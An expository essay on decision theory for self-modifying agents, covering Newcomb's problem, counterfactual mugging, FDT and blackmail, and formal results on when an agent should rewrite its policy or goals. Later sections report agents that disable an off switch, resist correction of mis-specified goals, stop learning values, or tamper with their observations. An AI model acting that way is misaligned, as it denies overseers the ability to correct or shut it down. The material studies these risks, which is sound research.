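Suppose a program that follows CDT will face Newcomb's problem, with the predictor who is right 99% of the time, and can rewrite itself to take only the opaque box. If it does so before the prediction, the predictor will find the rewritten program and will probably put the million in the box. The program can expect $990,000 if it rewrites itself and $11,000 if it doesn't, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the rewrite.

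If the chance to rewrite comes after the prediction, the rewrite can no longer affect what is in the opaque box and only makes the program leave $1,000 behind. CDT therefore counts it as a loss, and the program should pay up to $1,000 to avoid it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first calculation. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, defends taking both boxes but calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit to one box before the prediction should do so. By commitment he means turning the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. On his view nobody can rationally decide to take one box, but a rational agent might still take one because it would no longer be deciding anything.

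Yudkowsky and Soares use early commitment to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion case. A CDT agent would welcome an early chance to commit to taking only one box, but it would refuse an equally early chance to commit to not smoking, because abstaining never affects the lesion. They conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters for decisions, though many defenders of CDT treat them as alike.

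If the predictor goes by the agent's genes, no moment in the agent's life is early enough to count as "before the prediction". But Cooper and colleagues point out that one could in principle imagine choosing the agent's genes before its birth, and that from this standpoint CDT favours genes for taking one box.

The value of a rewrite to one-boxing drops for a CDT agent when the predictor acts, but for an EDT agent it drops when the agent learns what the predictor did. When both boxes are transparent, an EDT agent values the rewrite at $979,000 until it looks, even if the predictor has already acted, because taking one box would still be good evidence that the million is there. Once it has seen the million, it too regards the rewrite as a loss of $1,000.

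### The successor that a CDT agent would build

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) analyzes a case in which a program gets two chances to rewrite itself. Someone is about to copy the program, and the two copies will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Before it is copied, the program should rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the payoff will rise from 1 to 2. If it doesn't, each copy can still rewrite itself afterward, but neither will. Each reasons that its own rewrite can't affect the other copy, and that it gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does. The best choice changes in the same way for a programmer. Someone writing the original should make it cooperate, but someone who can edit only one of the finished copies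 should make that copy defect.

The program's preferences are the same before and after the copying. Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" for those preferences together with the program's method of working out what would happen if it acted differently, and they say this target has moved. Before the copying, the method lets the other copy's behaviour vary with the program's choice, and afterwards it holds that behaviour fixed.

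A CDT agent that foresees this drift has a reason to stop it. It should build a successor that always does what would have been best according to the agent's causal calculations at the moment of the rewrite. Some writers call this successor "Son of CDT".

Suppose the program rewrites itself at 7:00. Predictor A examined it at 6:00, predictor B will examine it at 8:00, and it will face both pairs of boxes at noon. Both predictors predict with 99% reliability what the program will do at noon, however it has rewritten itself. The table gives the average winnings of two possible successors.

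| Successor | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Takes one box only if the prediction came after 7:00 | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |

At 7:00 the CDT agent chooses the second successor. A has already filled the box or left it empty, so the agent calculates that the exception for earlier predictions adds $1,000.

Critics find this arbitrary. The two predictors offer the same money with the same reliability, and the successor treats them differently only because one acted before 7:00. If the program had rewritten itself at 5:00, it would have built a successor that took one box from both. Arbital's *Son of CDT* says the moment of the rewrite has "magical significance" for the successor, and that any agents the successor creates will treat the same moment as special.

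Soares and Fallenstein argue that this could be expensive, because anyone who has a copy of the original code can set up a problem that began before the rewrite. In their example, a researcher has the code of a wealthy trading program and can release a virus that will cost both him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. The program can still rewrite itself to refuse, but the researcher can work out from the old code whether it will, and if so, he won't release the virus. A CDT agent, however, reasons that its choice now has no effect on his prediction. If he will release the virus anyway, refusing will cost the agent $150 million instead of $100 million. By this reasoning, an agent that is sure he will release it should even pay up to $50 million to avoid the rewrite.

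Defenders can reply that results are counted from 7:00 because that is when the agent made its choice, and a choice can affect only what comes after it. Someone who signs a contract on Tuesday can influence people who rely on it from then on, but not someone who made up his mind on Monday. On this view, the $979,000 by which the first successor does better with A was not available at 7:00. Agents that build the first successor do well with A because at 6:00 they were already the kind of program that would build it.

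If only causal effects count, this seems a good defence of the choice at 7:00, but it doesn't justify building a CDT agent in the first place. A designer starting from scratch acts before either prediction is made, so CDT itself favours a design that takes one box in both cases. The two sides can therefore agree about what to build and still disagree about what changes an existing CDT agent should make to itself.

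Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, tries to avoid the choice between early and late standpoints. He had long favoured taking both boxes, but came to find it self-pitying to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality. He distinguishes the act of taking a box from the decision that causes it, by which he means all the beliefs, desires and intention behind the act. The act comes too late to influence the predictor, but the decision may already be in place when she makes her prediction. If so, the decision is a common cause of the prediction and the act, and deciding on one box helps to bring about the million. He compares this with a story in which smoking is harmless but the desire to smoke causes cancer. In that case one should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

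This works well for the toxin puzzle, where the agent knows by the evening that it must have formed its intention before midnight. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the boxes only after the prediction. Spohn suggests that the agent may have been committed to one box all along and may discover this by deliberating, just as people can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The account also doesn't help an agent that finds it was committed to two boxes all along, because the opaque box is probably already empty.

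### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, one can blame the trouble on the strange link between the choice and the box. Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009, is a different way to raise the question of when to start counting results, because the agent chooses after learning that it has lost a coin flip. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version in which the agent knows the full setup. A perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing otherwise.

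| | Heads | Tails | Average before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth (0.5 × $100) − (0.5 × $10) = $45, so an agent should pay up to $45 for a rewrite that makes it one. Now suppose that the agent did not rewrite itself and the coin has landed heads. Paying now costs it $10 and gains it nothing, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse.

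A UDT agent pays because it would have wanted to commit to paying before the flip. Demski and colleagues compare this to utilitarianism among the agent's possible selves, in which the self that sees heads gives up $10 so that the self that sees tails can have $100. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm, which receives its own source code and a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output. "The coin landed heads" is then one possible input, and the algorithm has to choose an output for each possible input.

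To get the $45, the agent must compare whole policies instead of single acts, and it must also keep using the probabilities it had before the flip. The second requirement is why the theory is called "updateless". As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out, an agent that has already updated on what it saw can compare policies and still reach the same answer as if it had compared acts. Given heads, the policy of paying is worth −$10 and the policy of refusing is worth $0.

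A biased coin shows how much depends on those earlier probabilities. If the probability of heads is h, the policy of paying is worth

(1 − h) × $100 − h × $10 = $100 − $110h,

which is positive as long as h is less than 10/11, or about 91%. If h is 90%, paying is worth $1 beforehand, and a UDT agent that sees heads hands over its $10. If h is 95%, paying is worth −$4.50, and the agent refuses. In both cases it knows that the coin landed heads, and it stands to lose the same $10 by paying.

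The same structure can arise without a supernatural predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a High or Low card and may show it. Suppose the two cards are equally likely, and that another player, Bob, then names a probability p that her card is High, after which she loses p² dollars. If she has drawn Low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows a Low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so she loses $1 whenever she draws High, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents a game. If Alice follows UDT, she therefore hides a Low card, and loses 25 cents she could have saved by showing it. Hiding it is the better policy as long as Bob understands how she plays.

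### The case for deciding from where one is

Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to blackmail, using functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent considers what would happen if the mathematical function it uses to decide gave one output or another, both in the agent's own head and in any accurate prediction of it. In their example, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish damaging information unless the agent pays her $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

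Suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. An agent that would pay always receives the letter and loses $1,000. An agent that would refuse is occasionally blackmailed by mistake, and loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even when it has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. It pays if the error rate is above 0.1%, because refusing then costs more than $1,000 on average.

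Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds the advice to refuse blackmail insane. He thinks someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on any future blackmailer, should obviously pay. People who refuse are blackmailed less often, but this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

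More importantly, he argues that whether FDT agents do better depends on how we measure success. If we compare agents who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. If we compare agents before any letter has gone out, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $900 on average. Both comparisons are correct. Schwarz thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them, but he doesn't claim he can prove that either.

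William MacAskill makes the same complaint with a more extreme example, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 and the left-hand one is free. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right-hand box and therefore put a bomb in the left-hand one. If results are counted from before the prediction, a policy of taking the left-hand box carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of death, while a policy of taking the right-hand box always costs $100. Unless dying is at least as bad as losing $10²⁶, an FDT agent takes the left-hand box and is blown up. MacAskill considers this plainly irrational, since the agent knows about the bomb and could save its life for $100.

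Supporters of FDT answer that almost nobody who follows it will ever be in this position. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues similarly that the situations in which FDT does worse are less likely than those in which it does better. That is true in Bomb, but it gives a reason to refuse the $100 only to someone who already agrees to weigh the situations by how likely they were beforehand. The critics, when they appeal to the agent's present situation, likewise assume that one should count results from that moment.

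MacAskill also suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. CDT and EDT are usually meant as accounts of which acts are rational, whereas much of the argument for FDT concerns which procedure is best to have. If so, someone could build an agent that refuses blackmail and still think that each refusal that leaves the agent worse off is irrational, just as Parfit thought the drugged man's acts were irrational.

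Moving the starting point far enough back can produce strange advice even without a predictor. Schwarz imagines someone who knows that having children will make his life miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the son would probably never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children, although he already exists whatever he chooses. Schwarz sees no sense in which people who follow FDT do better here.

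FDT also has a technical gap. An FDT agent has to consider what would be true if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not give. Schwarz notes that there is no good account of how to assign probabilities under such an impossible supposition. Soares and Fallenstein, who favour this approach, agree that nobody has formalised it satisfactorily.

### Binding as an excuse

Perhaps CDT's bad results should be blamed on the agent's lack of willpower. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the rule. They were discussing puzzles with infinitely many choices, but the principle would also excuse CDT whenever an agent could have avoided poor results by binding itself in time. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham shows that the principle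 has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and recommends rejecting it. He explores an alternative on which the agent acts on whichever plan looked best by its initial probabilities, and so does not need to bind itself. Schwarz, by contrast, has some sympathy for the view that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself.

Most people can't bind themselves very well, so being unable to do so excuses many human failures, but it excuses fewer failures by a program that can edit its own code. If such a program could have locked in a refusal to pay blackmail but neglected to, it made a mistake by CDT's own standards. If it first heard of the problem after the prediction, it could have bound itself in time only by preparing for problems it had no particular reason to expect.

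Schwarz suggests that changing what an agent cares about, without changing its decision theory, can bring many of the benefits of refusing blackmail. In the blackmail case above, giving in saves a CDT agent $999,000. If the agent is proud enough to consider giving in worse than losing that amount, it will refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave it alone. Similarly, a CDT agent that cares about its copy's payoff as much as its own will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both cases the agent's choice best serves its goals at the time it acts, so the early and late standpoints don't conflict. But the agent now has different goals, and someone who cares only about the money may not accept that change.

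### Being stuck with a poor prior

An updateless agent judges its choices by the probabilities it started with, which may have been bad. This matters especially for an agent that learns a lot after it is built, because its earliest opinions are its least informed.

Suppose that Omega repeats the counterfactual mugging every day with the same coin. On tails, it pays $100 if the agent would have paid that day, given the flips so far. The agent starts out 99% sure that the coin is fair and gives a 1% probability to its having two heads. In fact it has two heads. After k heads in a row, the agent weighs the possibility that the coin is fair by the initial probability that it is fair *and* gives such a run, which is 0.99/2ᵏ. In that case, being willing to pay today is worth $45. If the coin has two heads, being willing to pay costs $10. So the agent pays as long as

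(0.99/2ᵏ) × $45 > 0.01 × $10,

which holds for k up to 8. It pays on the first nine days, loses $90 and then stops.

The example suggests a first reply to the objection: updateless agents can learn. A policy can prescribe one act after eight heads and another after nine, and Soares and Fallenstein say that conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy. Moreover, if the coin had been fair, an agent willing to pay on heads would have earned an average of $45 a day, which an agent that always refuses on heads would have missed.

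The reply works only if the agent's prior gives the truth a high enough probability. If the agent had started by giving the two-headed coin a probability of one in a trillion, it would have paid for 43 days. If it had started with a probability of zero, it would pay forever, however many heads it saw. A CDT agent with the same zero prior would lose nothing, because it refuses to pay whenever it sees heads. An agent also can't assign a probability to something it can't conceive of. *Embedded Agency* calls UDT an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but adds that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations.

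The agent could therefore start later, fixing its policy now with its current probabilities. It would then not have to act on its earliest opinions. But it would lose the benefits of policies that needed to be in place earlier. If the coin has already landed heads, for example, a policy chosen now will not include paying. The complaint about 7:00 also returns, because an agent that fixes its policy an hour later may choose a different one.

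Another reply is to replace the agent's actual starting probabilities with those that a sensible agent would have had, so that a badly made agent need not keep acting on its maker's mistakes. However, the idea of an earlier standpoint doesn't determine which parts of the agent's present knowledge the sensible agent would have had. Suppose the agent knows that the coin was biased 95% towards heads and that it landed heads. The agent should refuse to pay if the sensible agent would have known about the bias, but should pay if the sensible agent would have taken the coin to be fair.

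In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn offers a way to compare standpoints without simply favouring the earliest. He thinks an agent planning ahead must judge whether each of its possible future states of mind would be superior to its present one, inferior to it or neither. Becoming better informed makes the agent's standpoint superior, and forgetting or being brainwashed makes it inferior, while a change of taste may do neither. Roughly, the agent should seek superior standpoints, guard against inferior ones and not worry about the rest.

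This gives a good reason not to let an ignorant early self overrule a well-informed later one about whether a coin is fair. Its implications are less clear once the coin has landed. The self that has seen heads knows more, which seems to favour refusing. But a UDT agent also knows that the coin landed heads. It doesn't treat that as a reason to disregard what would have happened on tails, and even a very well-informed person could still wonder whether to disregard it.

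### Which problems are fair

Any procedure can look bad if the problems may include demons like the one that kills everyone who uses CDT. A bad procedure can also look good if a predictor rewards exactly those agents who follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Comparisons of decision theories by their results therefore usually include a fairness condition, under which payoffs may depend on what the agent does or would do, but not on how it reasons.

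Demski and colleagues illustrate the condition by saying that a fair environment may punish agents for walking east, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. In their formal version, two policies must have the same expected utility if they lead to the same outward behaviour once any self-modifications have taken effect. They need some such assumption for their theorems about agents that don't want to modify themselves, because otherwise the environment could punish an agent just for not modifying itself.

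Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower condition. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour *in the problem at hand*. They count Newcomb's problem as fair, since an agent's reasons for taking one box don't affect the outcome, and they know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

Schwarz objects that this definition of fairness gives different results for different readings of "depends". A defender of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. A defender of EDT can say that the relevant dependence is evidential, in which case EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz concludes that there is no neutral definition of fairness on which FDT always wins. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe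 a case that they cannot classify in a principled way. Someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The penalty depends only on what people do, but the FDT agent always incurs it, while a CDT agent may not.

The two versions of the condition differ on whether a problem that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge is fair. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the demon fills the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge problem, including FDT agents, but someone who would take one box in the original problem will probably find the opaque box empty. The Revenge problem is unfair under the narrower condition, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem, but fair under the version that Demski and colleagues use, because what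 the agent would do there is part of its policy. Schwarz sees no reason to think it less fair than Newcomb's problem, since the demon rewards a disposition in both.

If one admits the Revenge problem, whether an agent should make itself a one-boxer depends on how likely it is to face each problem. Suppose the demon in the Revenge problem is also right 99% of the time. An agent that would take one box in the original problem averages $11,000 in the Revenge problem, and one that would take two averages $991,000, a difference of $980,000. In the original problem, the one-boxer is ahead by $979,000. So if the agent faces at most one of the two problems, becoming a one-boxer raises its expected winnings only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge problem.

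A commenter on Schwarz's second post argues that people are far more likely to be rewarded for being trustworthy than to meet a demon who punishes them for it. People constantly judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, and those who reliably behave well when trusted get more chances to cooperate. Schwarz replied that real people also care about others, their own integrity and their reputation, so many of these everyday cases may not be Newcomb problems. If someone already wants most to honor the trust placed in them, a CDT agent with the same values would honor it too.

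## Forecasting the changed agent and scoring it by present goals

Judging a rewrite in advance requires a forecast of what the changed agent will do and a set of goals to score it by, no matter when one starts counting results. A mistake about either can make a ruinous rewrite look good.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, an agent chooses at each step both an action in the world, such as a chess move, and the policy it will use at the next step. If it chooses its current policy again, it stays unchanged. In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy, and its later self acts to maximize that function. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's power to modify itself so that a safety guarantee also covers agents with less of that power.

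Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent cares less about later steps, so it multiplies their utility by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the one after. A utility of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in this case. The value of an action is the expected utility of the present step plus γ times the value of everything that follows.

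Agents can differ in how they work out the value of what follows:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future by the goals it will have then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goals, but assumes that its later acts will come from its present policy, as if the rewrite had no effect on them.
- A realistic agent forecasts what the changed agent would do and scores that by its present goals.

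In an example with invented numbers, an agent earns a reward of 1 per step by acting well and has a discount factor of 0.9. It can make a change that adds 0.5 to its reward now but makes all its later actions worthless by its present goals. For the hedonistic score, suppose the change also installs goals under which any action earns 2 per step.

| | This step | Later steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
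| Stay the same | 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 |
| Change, scored realistically | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Change, scored ignorantly | 1.5 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10.5 |
| Change, scored hedonistically | 1.5 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 19.5 |

Only the realistic agent refuses. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to keep earning 1 a step. The hedonistic agent may have its facts right, since its later self would award itself 2 a step, but the present agent has no reason to care about those awards.

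This example departs from the paper's model. The paper's hedonistic formula applies the new goals to the present step as well, which would give 2 + 18 = 20. The paper keeps utilities between 0 and 1 and gives no bonus for the rewrite itself. Without the bonus, the ignorant agent would score both options at 10 and be indifferent.

A realistic agent accepts a change when the gain outweighs the loss. It would accept the damage if the immediate bonus were more than 9. It would also give up 0.5 now for a change that raised its later earnings to 1.2 a step, because that is worth 0.5 + (0.9 × 12) = 11.3. An ignorant agent would refuse this improvement because it counts the cost but not the benefit, and so values the change at 0.5 + 9 = 9.5.

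### What the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. They assume throughout that beliefs and utilities are "modification-independent", meaning that the agent's utility and what it expects to observe depend on what it does in the world, not on the rewriting itself.

By Theorem 14, an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent is to install, at every step, a utility function that awards 1 to everything. Utility can't exceed 1 at any step, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), and this one reaches that limit whatever happens in the world. The chess program that replaces its goals with a constant 1 is an example. After the change, it may no longer prefer any outcome to another, or it may aim only to survive so that it keeps receiving its score, which could make it hard to stop.

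Theorem 15 compares two policies that take the same actions in the world but install different successors at one step. If the available policies also do not depend on past rewrites, both get the same ignorant score, because that score is calculated as if the present policy will choose all later actions. An ignorant agent may therefore install a harmful successor by accident.

Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic score, every policy the agent later uses will choose as well, by the original goals, as the initial policy would have in the same situation. The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so installing this successor lowers the expected value of the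 agent's present action. The agent could do better by taking the same act in the world and keeping its initial policy. An optimal agent therefore won't install the bad successor, and the same reasoning applies to whatever successor it does install.

A realistic agent performs well by its original goals almost by definition, as the paper acknowledges, because the realistic score is expected success by those goals. The theorem shows that its successors also perform well by those goals, even if the agent breaks ties between equally good successors at random. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that acts in the same way.

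The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor may still be disposed to act badly in a situation that never arises. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board software so that it reports a win, since this changes what the program observes but not its goals.

### Learning what a change does

The agents in these theorems know what each rewrite will do. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a test for agents that have to learn this by trial and error. The agent crosses a small grid to reach a gold coin worth 50 points, which ends the game. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 points, but it then moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold.

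A learning program drank the whisky when it used Q-learning but learned to avoid it when it used a similar algorithm called Sarsa. Q-learning in effect values the whisky ignorantly, because it estimates the value of a move by assuming that the best available moves will follow. After the whisky, the best plan is still to walk straight to the gold, so Q-learning values drinking at 55 before discounting, even though the agent will mostly stagger about. Sarsa bases its estimates on the moves the agent actually makes next, so they come to include the staggering and in effect value the whisky realistically.

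The gridworlds paper attributed the difference to Q-learning being "off-policy", meaning that it learns about the best policy while following another, whereas Sarsa learns about the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation fails. One of their versions of Sarsa still learns about its own policy, but bases its estimates on the moves the policy selects, before the whisky interferes with them. Like Q-learning, this version drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa avoided it, as did an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward. The difference therefore depends on whether the estimates reflect the moves the agent will really make.

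Someone judging a learning agent therefore can't assume that training on rewards has taught it not to damage itself. Accurate self-forecasting also has a drawback. The two algorithms that avoided the whisky learned to disable an off switch that might have interrupted them, while the two that drank it left the switch alone.

### When present goals favour new ones

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps pursuing it. Theorem 16 makes this argument precise. However, scoring by present goals does not always favour keeping them.

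There is an exception when others can see the change. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out that an agent may do better by its present goals if it adopts new ones that lead others to treat it better. Suppose the agent in the example above adopts goals that make its own acts worth only 0.8 a step by its present standards, but other agents then trust it and provide another 0.5 a step. If adopting the goals does not itself lower the score, the realistic score is 1 + (0.9 × 13) = 12.7, so the agent should adopt them. Gauthier's constrained maximisers gain in a similar way. Theorem 16 does not cover such cases because it assumes that the rewriting does not affect what the agent observes.

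An agent's present goals may also lead it to approve of a change directly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that this is a particular risk when the agent has learned its goals rather than received them from a designer.

Realistic scoring can also preserve something the agent's designers would like to change. If they described its goals wrongly, it will resist being corrected, because the corrected agent would do worse by its present goals. For the same reason, an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value may want to stop learning. If rationality covers only the choice of means, the agent may be rational to resist in both cases, but its designers will still regret having built it that way.

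Everitt and colleagues describe a related problem with exploration. Suppose an agent makes a random move one time in ten and expects these moves to earn 0.5 instead of 1, even allowing for anything it might learn from them. It then expects exploring to reduce its reward by 0.05 a step, or 0.5 in total, so the realistic score is higher if it removes the random moves. This is true even if a move it has never tried would in fact earn twice as much as its usual ones, because the score relies on the agent's beliefs, which are wrong in this case even though its goals are fine.

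### Requiring a strict gain

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar result about an agent that values its successors realistically. His agent changes its policy only if the change is a strict improvement, and he showed that it never changes. For the agent to expect a strict gain from switching, the other policy would have to be worth more than its own after at least one possible observation. But the agent's own policy already picks the best combination of act and next policy in every situation, so no other policy can be worth more.

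The result assumes, among other things, that the agent's discount factor is constant. Suppose instead that an agent halves the value of anything it has to wait for, however long the wait. Today it prefers 15 in six days to 10 in five, because it halves both. On the fifth day it will prefer the 10, because it will then halve only the 15. It can therefore strictly gain today by installing a successor that will wait for the 15.

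The environment also must not be able to read or alter the agent's program. This excludes predictors that inspect the agent's code, and rewriting itself can be well worthwhile for an agent that faces one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the result and adds the premise that the agent has enough computing power to do the calculations.

Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result would also hold for an ignorant agent. Such an agent is indifferent between successors, so a rule against changing without a strict gain stops it from changing. But the rule protects the agent only while it is indifferent. In the invented example, the ignorant agent expects a strict gain of 0.5 and makes the ruinous change.

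Hibbard treats changes of belief differently from changes of goals. If an agent uses its present model of the world to forecast how a rival model would perform, its own model will score higher even when the rival is more accurate. The agent should instead compare the two by how well they fit its past observations. So a judge should hold the agent's goals fixed when scoring a rewrite, but not its beliefs.

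### How small mistakes can grow

Both results assume that the agent never makes a suboptimal choice, which is unrealistic in a complicated world. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) considered four kinds of imperfection in an agent, each with a limit on its size, and worked out the largest loss that each could cause. The examples in the table use a discount factor of 0.9.

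| What the agent gets wrong | Largest loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices: the first one falls short of the best by up to ε | ε/γ^(t−1) at step t, but never more than 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.1: a loss of 0.1 at step 1, and of all 10 from step 45 |
| Its goals: the utility of each step is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: a loss of 0.2 |
| Its beliefs: the probability of any next observation is off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: a loss of 1.65 |
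| Its patience: it discounts the future too heavily | Depends on the two discount factors | 0.9 instead of 0.95: a loss of about 8.5 out of 20 |

Only the loss from imperfect choices grows over time. The bound on it follows in a few steps:

1. The agent's first choice, which includes its choice of successor, costs at most ε. Measured from step 1, its expected total is therefore within ε of the best possible.
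2. Let δ be the expected shortfall at step t, measured from step t. This is how much more the agent could expect from then on if it began to act optimally.
3. Measured from step 1, that shortfall counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ, because of the discounting.
4. The agent could have done the same things up to step t and acted optimally afterwards. Its loss measured from step 1 is therefore at least γ^(t−1) × δ.
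5. That loss is at most ε, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1).
6. An agent can't lose more than everything, so δ is also at most 1/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound doubles about every seven steps. An ε of 0.1 allows a shortfall of 0.29 at step 11, 0.82 at step 21 and 6.8 at step 41. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound doubles about every 69 steps.

Tětek and colleagues show that the worst case can almost happen. Suppose a chain of successors earns 1 a step for the first 44 steps and nothing after that. Discounted to the start, the missing earnings are worth 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so the first agent in the chain is within 0.1 of perfect. Measured from step 45, the loss is the full 10. Setting ε to zero makes the bound zero at every step, which gives Theorem 16 again.

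The contrast with agents that can't modify themselves depends on how one describes their errors. A fixed policy could also prescribe 44 good acts followed by bad ones, and it would be just as close to perfect at the start. Tětek and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an agent that can't modify itself stays within ε of the best at every step. They assume this of the self-modifying agent only at the first step, since its successors may be worse at choosing. They identify the danger that an agent can hand over its decisions to a successor that doesn't meet the agent's own standard.

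Errors in goals, beliefs or patience don't grow in this way, because an agent that optimises perfectly keeps applying the same slightly wrong standard. If it misjudges the value of each policy by at most 0.1, it can lose at most 0.2, because it may underrate the best policy by 0.1 and overrate the one it picks by 0.1. Each successor does as well by the agent's standard as the agent would have done, so later changes don't add to the loss. The loss can still be large, as it is for the impatient agent in the table.

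These are worst cases, and the analysis doesn't show how often they occur. The collapse at step 45 hardly matters if the agent's discounting reflects what everyone concerned cares about, but it matters a great deal if the designers care equally about every step and used discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

### What an evaluator that makes mistakes should require

An evaluator that may be wrong by up to ε about the value of each option should accept a change only if the estimated gain is more than 2ε. The change is then an improvement even if the evaluator has overrated it by ε and underrated staying the same by ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, the evaluator should reject a change that seems to raise the agent's value from 10 to 10.15, because staying the same could be worth 10.1 and the change only 10.05.

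If the evaluator can't insist on such a margin, it should at least compare each candidate with the original agent as well as with the latest version. If it accepts anything that looks better than the latest version, and makes fresh errors each time, each change could lose almost 0.2, and fifty changes could lose nearly the whole value of 10. If every candidate must also look at least as good as the original would be in the same situation, the total loss can't be more than 0.2.

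A margin doesn't protect the distant future if the evaluator discounts it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a successor that gains an extra 0.4 at once, works for 44 steps and then stops is worth about 10.3 when scored from the start, so even an evaluator that never makes mistakes should accept it. If the people who rely on the agent will care as much about step 45 as about step 1, the evaluator should also score the successor from later steps, and reject it if it falls far short at any step it is likely to reach.

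It is hard to forecast and score a changed agent far in advance, so the evaluator can check it at intervals instead. If the evaluator confirms every ten steps that the agent is within 0.1 of the best it could do, the expected shortfall can't rise above 0.1/0.9¹⁰, or about 0.29, before the next check. This works only if the agent can't rewrite the check and somebody can correct an agent that fails it. Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody can make such a correction.

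It isn't enough for the agent to know that it makes mistakes, because its reasoning about them may contain the same errors, as Tětek and colleagues point out. They leave open whether knowing that it makes mistakes would make the agent more reluctant to modify itself. The margin should therefore come from something more reliable than the estimates it is meant to correct, such as a record of how far off earlier forecasts were. Even a good record may be little help if the successor is so capable that the evaluator can't forecast its individual acts.

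## Asking a procedure whether it would choose itself

A judge can use a forecast and a set of goals to score a procedure in one situation. But few procedures do best in every situation, so the judge also needs a decision theory to weigh good results in some against bad results in others. Comparing procedures by their worst results means using Maximin, while comparing them by their average results already means using expected utility, so it is no surprise if expected utility theory does best in that comparison.

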